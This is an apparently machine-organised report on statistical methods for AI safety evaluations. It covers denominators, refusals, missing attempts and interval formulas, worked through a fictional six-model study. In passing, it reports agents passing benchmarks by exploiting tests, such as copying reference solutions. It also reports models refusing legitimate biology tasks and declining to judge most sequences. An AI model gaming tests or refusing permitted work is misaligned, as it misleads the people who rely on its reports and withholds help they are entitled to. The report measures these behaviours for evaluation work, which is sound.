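# Statistics for AI evaluations that are checked repeatedly: denominators, intervals, power, repeated looks and control checks

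## What a sequential AI evaluation study is

An AI evaluation tests how a model behaves. Evaluators give the model a set of prepared situations, score what it does in each, and report a rate, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves or the share of tasks in which it does something its instructions forbid. In a sequential evaluation study, the evaluators inspect the results more than once, either while trials are still coming in or as the model being tested changes. For example, a laboratory might rerun its safety tests every month, or an outside tester might check the running total each Friday and stop early if it looks bad.

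*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) illustrates the problem of telling a real change in a model from chance variation. In its example, a study reports that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. If each figure rests on 1,000 trials, the difference is 4 cases against 9. Two samples from an unchanged model with 13 cases between them would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. With 100,000 trials behind each figure, chance alone would almost never produce a difference this large.

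### The vocabulary, with a coin

A coin toss is the simplest experiment with a yes-or-no result, and it is enough to introduce the terms.

A *scenario* is one test situation or prompt, which evaluators may run several times. A *trial* is one attempt by one model at one scenario, scored once for whether the behaviour occurred. An *event* is a trial in which the behaviour occurred. The *rate* is the number of events divided by the number of trials. If each trial is a coin toss and each event is a head, 52 heads in 100 tosses give an observed rate of 52%. The coin also has a true rate, the share of heads it would give over an endless run of tosses, which nobody can observe. Most of the statistics concerns how far the observed rate may be from the true rate.

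A *look* is any inspection of results that could lead to stopping, continuing, changing or announcing something. Someone who plans 500 coin tosses and counts the heads after every 100, prepared to declare the coin biased after any of those counts, takes five looks. Checking that the tosses are still going without seeing the number of heads is not a look.

A *confidence interval* is a range around the observed rate, and it comes from a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of studies, usually 95%. The textbook method, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for language models, starts from the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and the true rate. For an observed rate $p$ over $n$ independent trials,

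$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = p \pm 1.96 \times SE.$$

Fifty heads in 100 tosses give a standard error of 5 percentage points and an interval from about 40% to 60%.

*Coverage* is how often, over repeated studies, an interval method contains the true rate. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin 100 times and compute this interval. On average, 943 of the intervals will contain the true rate of 50%, so the coverage is 94.3%, slightly below the stated 95%. The shortfall can be much larger for rates near zero, which safety evaluators mostly deal with. Coverage describes the method over many studies rather than any single interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that a high proportion of people overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

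A *null hypothesis* is the claim of no difference that a test is designed to refute, such as that a coin is fair or that two coins land heads equally often. For models, it is usually that two models have the same rate or that one model's rate has not changed. Suppose we call a coin crooked if 100 tosses give at least 60 heads or at most 40. A *false positive* occurs when a fair coin is called crooked, which happens 5.7% of the time. A *false negative* occurs when a crooked coin passes the test, which happens in 46% of studies if the coin lands heads 60% of the time. *Power* is the chance that a study detects a difference of a stated size if it exists, so the power against that coin is 54%, and a pass is weak evidence that a coin is fair. With 400 tosses and cut-offs at 220 and 180 heads, the false-positive chance stays near 5% while the power against the same coin rises to about 98%. These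 figures assume a single look at the end; applying such a rule at several looks raises the false-positive chance.

### Why a rate is uncertain even on a fixed test

The coin comparison fits language models, even though they are computer programs, because they usually don't return the same output for the same input. They choose each piece of text at random from a list of weighted options. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but even at temperature zero the output can vary because of rounding in the arithmetic, differences in hardware and other requests the server is processing. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, one early difference can change the rest of the attempt.

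In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The share of tasks solved differed between each set-up's best and worst runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent at temperature zero scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. An improvement of two or three points, which is the size many papers report, could therefore be due to chance.

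Run-to-run variation tends to be concentrated in particular scenarios. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a mid-range model on 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, more than all the differences between configurations. But some models hardly vary on some tests. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each, and its partial-credit scores were identical across all five runs on 48 of them. Evaluators therefore have to measure run-to-run variation on their own model and test rather than use a figure from another study.

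Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same scenario, its rate would still be uncertain, because the scenarios are a sample of the equally good ones that could have been written. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is not reliably better, because either score would typically move by about 5 with a different 100 questions from the same source.

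Both kinds of variation fit in one formula, which follows from Miller's treatment. If evaluators run each of $n$ independently drawn scenarios $K$ times, the variance of the observed rate (the square of its standard error) is

$$\frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/K}{n},$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the true rate differs from scenario to scenario and $V_{\text{within}}$ how much outcomes vary, on average, when the same scenario runs again. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Extra scenarios shrink both. In Miller's example, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, running every scenario four times halves the variance compared with running it once, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it. So 200 trials made of 50 scenarios run four times generally carry less information than 200 scenarios run once, and an analyst who treats them as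 200 independent tosses will get an interval that is too narrow.

Whether the interval should account for the choice of scenarios depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. The interval for the broader quantity is wider because it also accounts for which questions were included in the test. Safety claims are nearly always of the broader kind, since people also care how an agent behaves outside the 50 situations written for a test. Mistakes by the *grader*, the person, program or model that decides whether a trial contains an event, are a further source of error.

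*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers came from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the figure does not describe what AI companies publish with their releases. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that error bars have lately become more common in those releases, though most show one standard error either side of the estimate. About 68% of such bars contain the true value, but viewers tend to read them as nearly certain to contain it.

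### Three kinds of study

In a *fixed-model study* the model stays the same while trials accumulate. Each model has one true rate, every look adds trials to the same total, and the interval narrows as the study goes on. This holds only if the model really is fixed, so evaluators who reach a model over the internet should ask for a pinned snapshot (an identifier for one unchanging version) rather than an alias (a general name that the provider can redirect to newer versions). *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one alias, deepseek-chat, that kept its name for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Even with a pinned snapshot, evaluators have to trust the provider. None of the nine model developers examined in the paper published anything that would let an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents.

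A *monitoring study* repeats the same test on a deployed model because the model may change. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) phrases the question as "Has the system's behavior changed?" *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) formalises the null hypothesis as the model's internal parameters being the same at the later check as at the start. A false positive is an alarm when nothing has changed, and a false negative is a missed change. Evaluators compare new results with a baseline because pooling every look into one rate would mix results from before and after a change. The study may also have no natural end date, which leaves unlimited time for false alarms to occur.

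Deployed models can change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes are unconfirmed because the providers they contacted either did not answer or declined to give details. The method tracks the probabilities a model assigns to the first fragment of its reply, which can shift after a change of hardware or serving software, so a flagged change may make no difference to the behaviour a safety evaluator wants to measure.

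A *release study* repeats the test on each new version that a developer announces. The evaluators already know that the model has changed, and they want to measure how far its rate has moved and in which direction. They can use trials on the old version only for comparison, not to calculate the new version's rate. Every release adds at least one more comparison, and so another chance of a false positive. The comparison also requires the scenarios, the grader and the agent's tools to stay the same, or to change in ways the evaluators can account for. Release studies are common. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers publish safety comparisons across versions.

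A study can change from one type to another while it is running. If a provider alters a supposedly pinned model in the third month, the evaluators are then running a monitoring study, possibly without knowing it.

### The constructed example

The rest of this report uses a fictional study as its worked example. Six models, each pinned to a snapshot, work as agents under instructions that forbid a particular action. An event is a trial in which the agent takes that action. Every month the evaluators write 50 new scenarios and run each one 4 times on every model, which makes 200 attempted trials per model at each look. They plan five looks, for a total of 250 scenarios and 1,000 attempted trials per model.

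This is a fixed-model study. The fresh scenarios cover a broader range of situations than 50 scenarios reused five times would, but a model's observed rate can rise or fall between months because the new scenarios happen to be more or less tempting. The evaluators have also fixed a set of control gates, which are pass-or-fail checks that a run must clear before anyone interprets its rates.

At the first look, Model A has 200 attempts. The testing infrastructure failed in 12, the model refused to begin the task in another 20, and events occurred in 3. Model B has 200 scored trials and 0 events.

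These results do not show that Model B is safer. If both models had the same true rate and the trials were independent, three events would all fall on one model about a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. The trials may not be independent, because Model A's three events could all come from a single scenario that it ran four times, and such an uneven split would then be even more likely. Model B's zero events also do not establish a rate of zero, because a model with a true rate of 1% would get through 200 independent trials without an event about 13% of the time. The evaluators cannot calculate Model A's rate until they decide whether the 12 failures and the 20 refusals belong in the *denominator*, the number of trials by which they divide the 3 events.

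## Choosing and reporting the denominator

In its first month, Model A produced 3 events. That is 1.5% of all 200 attempts, 1.6% of the 188 attempts in which the infrastructure worked, and 1.8% of the 168 in which the model also agreed to begin. Each rate is correct, but for a different question. The rates are close because Model A lost few attempts to infrastructure failures or refusals. When models refuse more often, changing the denominator can move a result from 28% to 83%, as it did in a biosecurity study described below.

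### Naming the unit

Evaluators first have to decide what they are counting. The worked example counts trials, but a study of a chatbot could count replies, conversations or users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people. If a behaviour had occurred in 400 of those sessions, the rate would be 0.1% of sessions. It would be 0.17% of people if each session belonged to a different person, and much less if a few heavy users accounted for all 400. A claim about how many people encounter the behaviour needs people in the denominator.

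The choice of unit also affects how much evidence a study contains. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents a program that screens plans for editing human genomes. The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but all 288 came from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of one gene. The paper reports that the rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 1.03% if the plans count as independent units, or 63.2% if the three templates do. In the worked example, the rate is per trial, but the independent units are the 50 scenarios.

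Broken scenarios should not be in any denominator. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. If 30% of the trials in a safety test were broken because the agent had no way to take the forbidden action, a rate of 1.5% over all trials would be 2.1% over the valid ones. Evaluators should remove a broken scenario from every model's results, under a rule that does not depend on how any model scored.

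### Accounting for every attempt

The count starts when an attempt is launched, not when it is scored. Before the first look, evaluators list every way an attempt can end. They then assign each attempt exactly one ending and check that the endings add up to the number launched. For the first month of the worked example, the account looks like this:

| How the attempt ended | Model A | Model B | What it shows about the behaviour |
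|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | 12 | 0 | Unknown |
| Provider's filter blocked the request | 0 | 0 | No event in the deployed system; unknown for the model alone |
| Model refused to begin | 20 | 0 | No event |
| Output truncated or unparseable | 0 | 0 | Unknown, unless an event is already visible |
| Completed but ungraded | 0 | 0 | Unknown until someone grades it |
| Scored, no event | 165 | 200 | No event |
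| Scored, event | 3 | 0 | Event |
| **Launched** | **200** | **200** | |

The rows with zeros belong in the account because later months may fill them. Trials in which the agent refuses halfway through or runs out of time would need further rows, since the agent may have taken the forbidden action before it stopped. An event before the cut-off still counts, but a trial cut off without an event is weaker evidence than a completed trial without one.

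*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models as graders, stores each malformed reply with its raw text and never converts it to the nearest valid answer. *JudgeSense* also warns that software that recognises refusals only in one model family's wording would report a refusal rate of zero for every other family.

Small errors in this sorting can change a finding. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat North Koreans and Americans differently, and counted refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I can't". In one set of 360 replies, the search at first found 71 refusals but missed another 20 because the model had typed a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 were about North Koreans. Including them raised the model's refusal rate for North Korean prompts from 1.15 to 1.76 times its rate for American ones.

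*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to keep full logs and categorise failures systematically. The guidance is mainly for capability tests, but safety studies need these records just as much. If evaluators rerun a failed attempt, they should log both the failure and the rerun. The rerun restores the balance between scenarios, but it doesn't show what would have happened in the lost attempt. The decision to rerun an attempt must never depend on whether it contained an event.

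### The question each rate answers

The evaluators observed an event in 3 of the 200 launched attempts. Nobody knows whether the 12 infrastructure failures contained events, so counting them as having none makes 3/200 the lowest possible rate over all 200 attempts.

The model took the forbidden action in 3 of the 188 runs where the test worked. The 188 includes refusals, because an agent that declines a task has not taken the forbidden action. This rate is usually the best headline figure for a safety claim about a model as people will use it.

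The rate of 3/168 measures how often the model took the forbidden action after agreeing to begin a task. It matters to someone whose tasks the model rarely refuses, but it can rise without any increase in the behaviour. If Model A had refused 100 tasks instead of 20 and still produced 3 events, this rate would be 3/88, or 3.4%, while the rate over working attempts would stay at 1.6%. Evaluators who track only the rate among accepted tasks could conclude that a model is more dangerous when it is only refusing more tasks.

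Medical researchers face the same problem when patients stop taking a drug or die during a trial. They call these intercurrent events, which by the regulators' definition "affect either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements" (quoted in *Using off-treatment sequential multiple imputation for binary outcomes to address intercurrent events*, 2025). In an AI evaluation, a refusal affects the interpretation of an attempt, and a crash removes the measurement.

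*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) reviews five strategies from the same regulatory guidance. Most of them have a counterpart in AI evaluation:

- **Treatment policy** compares patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it. The rate of 3/188 is similar, since it takes refusals as part of how the model behaves.
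- **A composite outcome** counts the interruption as part of the result. For Model A, the share of working attempts that ended in either an event or a refusal is 23/188, or 12.2%. A customer who needs the job done within the rules may care most about this figure.
- **A hypothetical strategy** asks what would have happened without the interruption. The rate of 3/168 answers this only if Model A would have behaved the same way on the tasks it refused as on those it accepted. That is doubtful, because models tend to refuse tasks that look risky.
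- **A principal stratum** is the subgroup that would avoid the interruption under every treatment being compared. For two models, it would be the scenarios that neither would refuse. *JudgeSense* does something close to this by comparing graders on the items they all answered. Beside that result it gives a harsher one, in which every refusal counts against the grader.

The fifth strategy, "while on treatment", uses only the data from before the interruption. The paper's objection is that this describes what to do with the data but not what quantity the study is trying to estimate, and the same objection applies to "We dropped the refusals" in an AI evaluation.

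### How much the missing attempts could matter

Model A's rate would be 15/200 (7.5%) if all 12 of its failed attempts would have contained events, and 3/200 (1.5%) if none would have. This range requires no assumption about why the attempts failed. It covers only these 200 attempts, so it does not include sampling uncertainty.

The worst case is unlikely, and evaluators can often narrow the range from the logs. If 9 of the 12 attempts failed before the model received the task, the model can't have caused those failures, so evaluators can reasonably leave them out. If the other 3 all contained events, the rate would be 6/191, or 3.1%.

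Using 3/188 as an estimate for all 200 attempts assumes that the failed attempts would have had events at the same rate as the rest, which would add about 0.2 of an event. If they were five times as likely to contain one, they would add about one event, and the rate would be 2.0%. Intermediate cases like this help readers see how strong the link between failures and behaviour would have to be to change the conclusion.

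Whether leaving out failures biases the rate depends on what caused them. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Missings Not At Random in the Estimand Framework* (2025) sets out the standard distinction. Data are *missing completely at random* if every case has the same chance of being lost, which makes the study smaller but does not bias its rate. Data are *missing at random* if the chance of loss is the same only within observable groups. For example, some scenarios may crash more than others regardless of what the agent does in them. Evaluators can correct for that by calculating the rate within each scenario and then averaging across scenarios. Otherwise the data are *missing not at random*, which includes losses that depend on the unseen outcome itself.

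Suppose a model takes the forbidden action in 50 of 1,000 attempts. The action often crashes the test machine, so half of those 50 attempts end without a result, compared with 2% of the others. The evaluators would see the action in 25 of the 956 remaining attempts. This rate of 2.6% is about half the true rate of 5%, and running more trials would not correct the error.

Crashes depend on what agents do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running one model on the same coding benchmark under six computing resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limits. On one task, some models began by installing large software libraries and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others chose a leaner method that avoided this. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest limits would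 have failed anyway, so dropping them from the denominator would have made the model look more successful than it was.

Model A's 12 failures are also suspicious, because Model B had none on the same scenarios. If attempts by the two models were equally likely to fail, independently of one another, all 12 failures would be Model A's in about one in 4,000 such studies. A single outage during Model A's runs could be an innocent explanation, and the timestamps would show whether there was one.

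### Refusals in two biosecurity studies

For comparison with their own screening program, Ali and colleagues asked three Claude models to judge the same 844 protein sequences. Of these, 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 were harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the toxin stand-ins but only 24 of the harmless sequences. The paper calculates the error rates twice, first leaving refusals out and then counting each refusal as a hazard warning:

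| Model | Toxin stand-ins flagged, refusals excluded | Toxin stand-ins flagged, refusals counted | Harmless sequences flagged, refusals excluded | Harmless sequences flagged, refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.1% | 83.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.4% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Haiku never refused, so its figures are the same however refusals are counted. For Opus, leaving refusals out gives 32 correct warnings out of the 114 toxin stand-ins it judged, or 28.1%. Counting refusals as warnings gives 400 out of 482, or 83.0%. If the surrounding software let a sequence through whenever the model gave no verdict, Opus would stop 32 of 482, or 6.6%. The right figure depends on what happens after a refusal in the deployed system. None of the three measures how well Opus can recognise a toxin, because it declined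 to judge most of them. As the paper notes, a refusal is correlated with hazard but is not a finding that the sequence is hazardous.

In a smaller test, the researchers counted refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, wrongly flagged 12 harmless sequences, which was 18% of the harmless sequences it gave a verdict on and 12% of all 100 harmless sequences. The researchers captured no response for 65 of the 200 sequences. Recording those as refusals would have made the model look far more cautious than the evidence supports.

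Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) used different denominators for different questions in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times each on 107 biology tasks, some legitimate and some with a concealed hazard. Of the 5,136 runs, 4,627 produced a scored verdict and the other 509 produced nothing usable.

Their refusal rates use all attempts as the denominator, so provider blocks, refusals by the model and attempts that went ahead add up to 100%. Together, these shares describe what a user of the service would experience. Their pass rates measure how often a model correctly judged whether a task should be accepted. These exclude refused and errored runs because those runs returned no decision to score.

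Both choices are reasonable, but readers can't compare the two kinds of rate directly. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge the legitimate tasks, the provider's filter blocked 40% of attempts and the model rejected another 20%, so the model rejected about a third of the attempts that reached it. The filter had already removed the most alarming tasks by its criteria, so those that reached the model weren't a random sample.

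Runs that left no usable result count as not blocked in the refusal rates. About 10% of all runs ended that way. If 10% of one configuration's runs did, its true refusal rate could be up to ten percentage points higher than published.

### At least one event in several attempts

Many studies run each scenario several times and count the scenario once if any run contains an event. This any-of-*k* rate is a different quantity from the rate per trial. If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of containing an event, the chance of at least one event in $k$ attempts is

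$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is about 14%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance that grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, although no single attempt has become more effective. The chance of at least one false alarm from the grader grows with extra attempts in the same way.

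The formula fails when some scenarios are more likely than others to produce an event. Model A's 3 events give a rate of 1.5% per trial whether they came from three scenarios or one, but the share of its 50 scenarios with at least one event would be 6% in the first case and 2% in the second. In the second case, that share might stay near 2% even with ten runs of each scenario, because the other 49 scenarios may never produce an event.

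Without the individual results, an any-of-*k* rate gives only a range for the rate per trial. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to several agents three times each and counted a request if at least one reply was harmful. One agent built on GPT-5.2 gave a harmful reply to 10 requests, or 20%. Between 10 and 30 of its 150 replies were therefore harmful, which is 6.7% to 20%. The paper gives average rates across runs in an appendix, and other studies should report them too.

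*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that published attack success rates often combine attempts in different ways and so estimate different quantities. Unequal numbers of attempts cause this problem even when two studies use the same definition. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked 3,810 passing attempts, from 29 combinations of model and benchmark, for cases where the agent had passed by exploiting the test, for example by copying the reference solution. They counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt on it had exploited the test, and they warn that unequal numbers of attempts may distort the comparisons.

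On the SWE Atlas TW benchmark, Claude Fable 5 had three attempts per task and violations on 5 of 50 tasks, or 10%. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had one attempt per task and a violation on 1 of 50, or 2%. If Fable 5 had three passing attempts on every task, each with the same independent chance of a violation, 10% would correspond to about 3.5% per attempt. The difference between 3.5% and 2% is less than one task in 50, so this comparison gives almost no evidence of improvement. On SWE-Bench Pro, the older Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task and a violation rate of 24.5%, while Fable 5 had one attempt and a rate of 73.5%. The extra attempts could only have raised Opus 4.7's rate, so they cannot explain the increase.

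Missing trials create the same imbalance even when a study planned equal attempts. Infrastructure failures left some of Model A's scenarios with fewer than four scored runs, so those scenarios had fewer chances to produce an event than Model B's. Evaluators also create this imbalance when they stop running a scenario after its first event. Evaluators who want an any-of-*k* rate should fix *k* and use the same number of scored runs for every model and scenario. Otherwise they should report the rate per trial.

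### Events among trials where the opportunity arose

Suppose that, according to the logs, Model A had the opportunity to take the forbidden action in only 60 of its trials. Its rate given the opportunity would be 3/60, or 5%. This is a better guide to how the agent might behave in a job where the opportunity comes up every time. The rate over all working attempts is still 1.6%, which reflects both how often the opportunity arises and how often the agent takes it.

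Conditional rates are easy to misread when the headline omits the condition. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that Opus 4.8 Max retrieved a known fix instead of working one out in 63% of its *successful* solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. The model solved 87.1% of the tasks, so it solved about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix.

Whether a task counts in the denominator can also depend on the behaviour being measured. Luo and colleagues calculate violation rates only over tasks that a model passed. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from the denominator. On SWE-Bench Pro, the violation rate fell from 73.5% of 49 tasks for Fable 5 to 11.1% of 36 tasks for Fable 5.1. To check whether the change in tasks explained the drop, the researchers recalculated Fable 5's rate on the same 36 tasks and got 66.7%. Over all 70 tasks that each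 model attempted, the violation rates were 56% and 6%. The fall is large with all three denominators, which makes it much more convincing than the first pair of figures alone. It may still not reflect better behaviour, because the models' access to the solutions may also have differed.

Defining an opportunity by the state of the test environment is safer than defining it by what the agent chose to do. Even then, a more capable agent may get further into its tasks and meet more opportunities, so evaluators should publish the number of opportunities alongside the number of working attempts.

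### Pooled rates and bare counts

A rate pooled across models may not describe any of them. In one of the two datasets that Kashif and colleagues studied, 17.5% of replies were refusals, but Llama 3.1 refused 52.5% of the time and the other two models never refused. Pooling Models A and B in the worked example gives 3 events in 388 working attempts, or 0.8%, which is about half of Model A's observed rate and is not useful for judging Model B.

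A rate pooled across different tests depends on the share of cases from each test. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of cases on one test suite and 0.7% on another. An equal mix would give a pooled rate of 15.6%, and a mix with nine times as many cases from the second suite would give 3.7%. If the mix changed between two looks, the pooled rate could rise or fall sharply even though the model stayed the same. A pooled rate is useful when its weights match something real, such as the mix of tasks the model will be used for.

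When evaluators pool several months of results from one pinned model tested under unchanged conditions, they should divide the total number of events by the sum of the monthly denominators. A plain average of the monthly percentages would give a month with many failed attempts as much weight as a complete one.

Companies and incident databases sometimes publish incident counts without the *exposure*, the amount of use in which those incidents could have happened. Suppose a company reports 10 incidents in one quarter and 20 in the next. If use grew from 1 million sessions to 4 million, the rate halved, from 10 to 5 per million. The count also depends on how many sessions the company reviews. If it reviewed 1% of sessions in the first quarter and 5% in the second, the count could rise fivefold with no change in use or behaviour. A count alone can show that a behaviour occurs and sets a minimum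 for how many times it has happened. To turn the count into a rate, readers need to know how many sessions were checked and how they were selected.

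## Putting an interval on one model's rate

Model A's 3 events in 200 attempts give an observed rate of 1.5%, but models with quite different true rates could produce the same count. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would have 3 or more events in 8% of such studies, and one with a true rate of 4% would have 3 or fewer in 4% of them. An interval expresses this uncertainty, and for rare behaviours its limits depend heavily on which formula the evaluators use.

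The formulas below apply to one look at one model and assume that the grader scored every trial correctly. Repeated looks, grader errors and comparisons between models need further corrections.

### Four formulas

Let $x$ be the number of events, $n$ the number of trials and $\hat p = x/n$ the observed rate. For a 95% interval, $z = 1.96$. For now, suppose that the trials are independent.

The *Wald interval* is the simple normal formula from the start of the report:

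$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

For 3 events in 200 trials, the Wald interval runs from −0.2% to 3.2%, although a rate cannot be negative. For 0 events, it runs from 0% to 0%, although 200 trials cannot prove that the behaviour never happens. The Wald method calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so when a model happens to show fewer events than expected from its true rate, the interval is both too low and too narrow.

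The *Wilson interval* calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead. It keeps every rate $p$ for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, so that $|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/4}.$$

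Since $z^2$ is close to 4, the interval's centre is roughly the rate after adding two imaginary events and two imaginary non-events. For 3 events in 200 trials, the interval is 0.5% to 4.3%. With no events, the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 1.9% for 200 trials.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities rather than a normal approximation. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more events would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would:

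$$\Pr(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

Software solves these equations with the beta distribution, which covers rates from 0 to 1. $B(q; a, b)$ is the rate below which a share $q$ of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ lies. The limits are then $p_L = B(0.025;\, x,\, n-x+1)$ and $p_U = B(0.975;\, x+1,\, n-x)$. When there are no events, $p_L$ is 0.

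The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before any data arrive, and updates it with the results. The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, and the interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution:

$$B(0.025;\, x+\tfrac12,\, n-x+\tfrac12) \quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\, x+\tfrac12,\, n-x+\tfrac12).$$

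By convention, the lower end is 0 when there are no events.

| Method | 3 events in 200 | 0 events in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.2% to 3.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.5% to 4.3% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.3% to 4.3% | 0% to 1.8% |
| Jeffreys | 0.4% to 3.9% | 0% to 1.2% |

The binomial formula also gives each method's exact coverage. For 200 independent trials and a few low true rates, it is:

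| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63.2% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 1.0% | 86.5% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 1.3% | 92.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 91.1% |

A model with a true rate of 0.5% has no events in 200 trials 37% of the time, and the Wald interval then always excludes the true rate. Coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals also dips at particular rates, but by less. For example, at a true rate of 1.3%, 7% of 200-trial studies have no events, and the Jeffreys upper limit is then 1.2%, just below the true rate.

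For a two-sided interval on a rare behaviour, Wilson is a sensible default. Clopper–Pearson never covers less than 95%, whatever the true rate, so it suits claims that other people will rely on, such as a claim that a rate is below a release threshold, but it is wider than most cases need. Jeffreys is often narrower, and it suits evaluators who already use Bayesian methods and can accept coverage that sometimes falls below 95%. Wald is adequate when both events and non-events are plentiful, which a common textbook rule defines as at least ten of each.

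None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from missing attempts. Over Model A's 188 working attempts, the Wilson interval is 0.5% to 4.6%, almost the same as the interval over all 200. But if all 12 missing attempts had contained events, the count would be 15/200 and the upper limit would be 12%. Evaluators who can't rule that out should take the interval's lower end from the smallest possible count and its upper end from the largest.

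### No events, and one-sided bounds

Model B had no events in 200 trials. Its rate can't be below zero, so the useful question is how high it could be. One answer is the highest rate at which a run without events would still have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln(1-p) = \frac{\ln 0.05}{n} \approx -\frac{3.0}{n}.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$, which is called the *rule of three*. For Model B, this rule and the exact calculation both give 1.5%. The bound means that a model with a rate of 1.5% or more would get through 200 independent trials without an event at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean that Model B's rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.5%.

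The number 3 depends on the confidence level, rising to 3.7 for 97.5% and 4.6 for 99%. The 97.5% figure corresponds to the Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 1.8%, because a two-sided 95% interval allows an error of 2.5% at each end. A report that gives an upper limit for a model with no events should therefore state whether the limit is one-sided.

Under this rule, evaluators need about 300 independent trials without an event to show that a rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single event in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

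*One-sided bounks* work for other counts too. Evaluators need an upper bound to support a claim that a rate is below some threshold, and a lower bound to support a claim that it is above one. For Model A's 3 events, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 3.8% and the lower bound is 0.4%. Together they form a 90% interval, since each can be wrong 5% of the time. Evaluators should therefore choose the direction before they see the results.

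Clopper–Pearson is safer than Wilson for one-sided claims. With no events in 200 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 1.3%. But a model with a true rate of 1.4% would show no events in 6% of such studies, and in each of those the bound would be too low.

### What the simulations found

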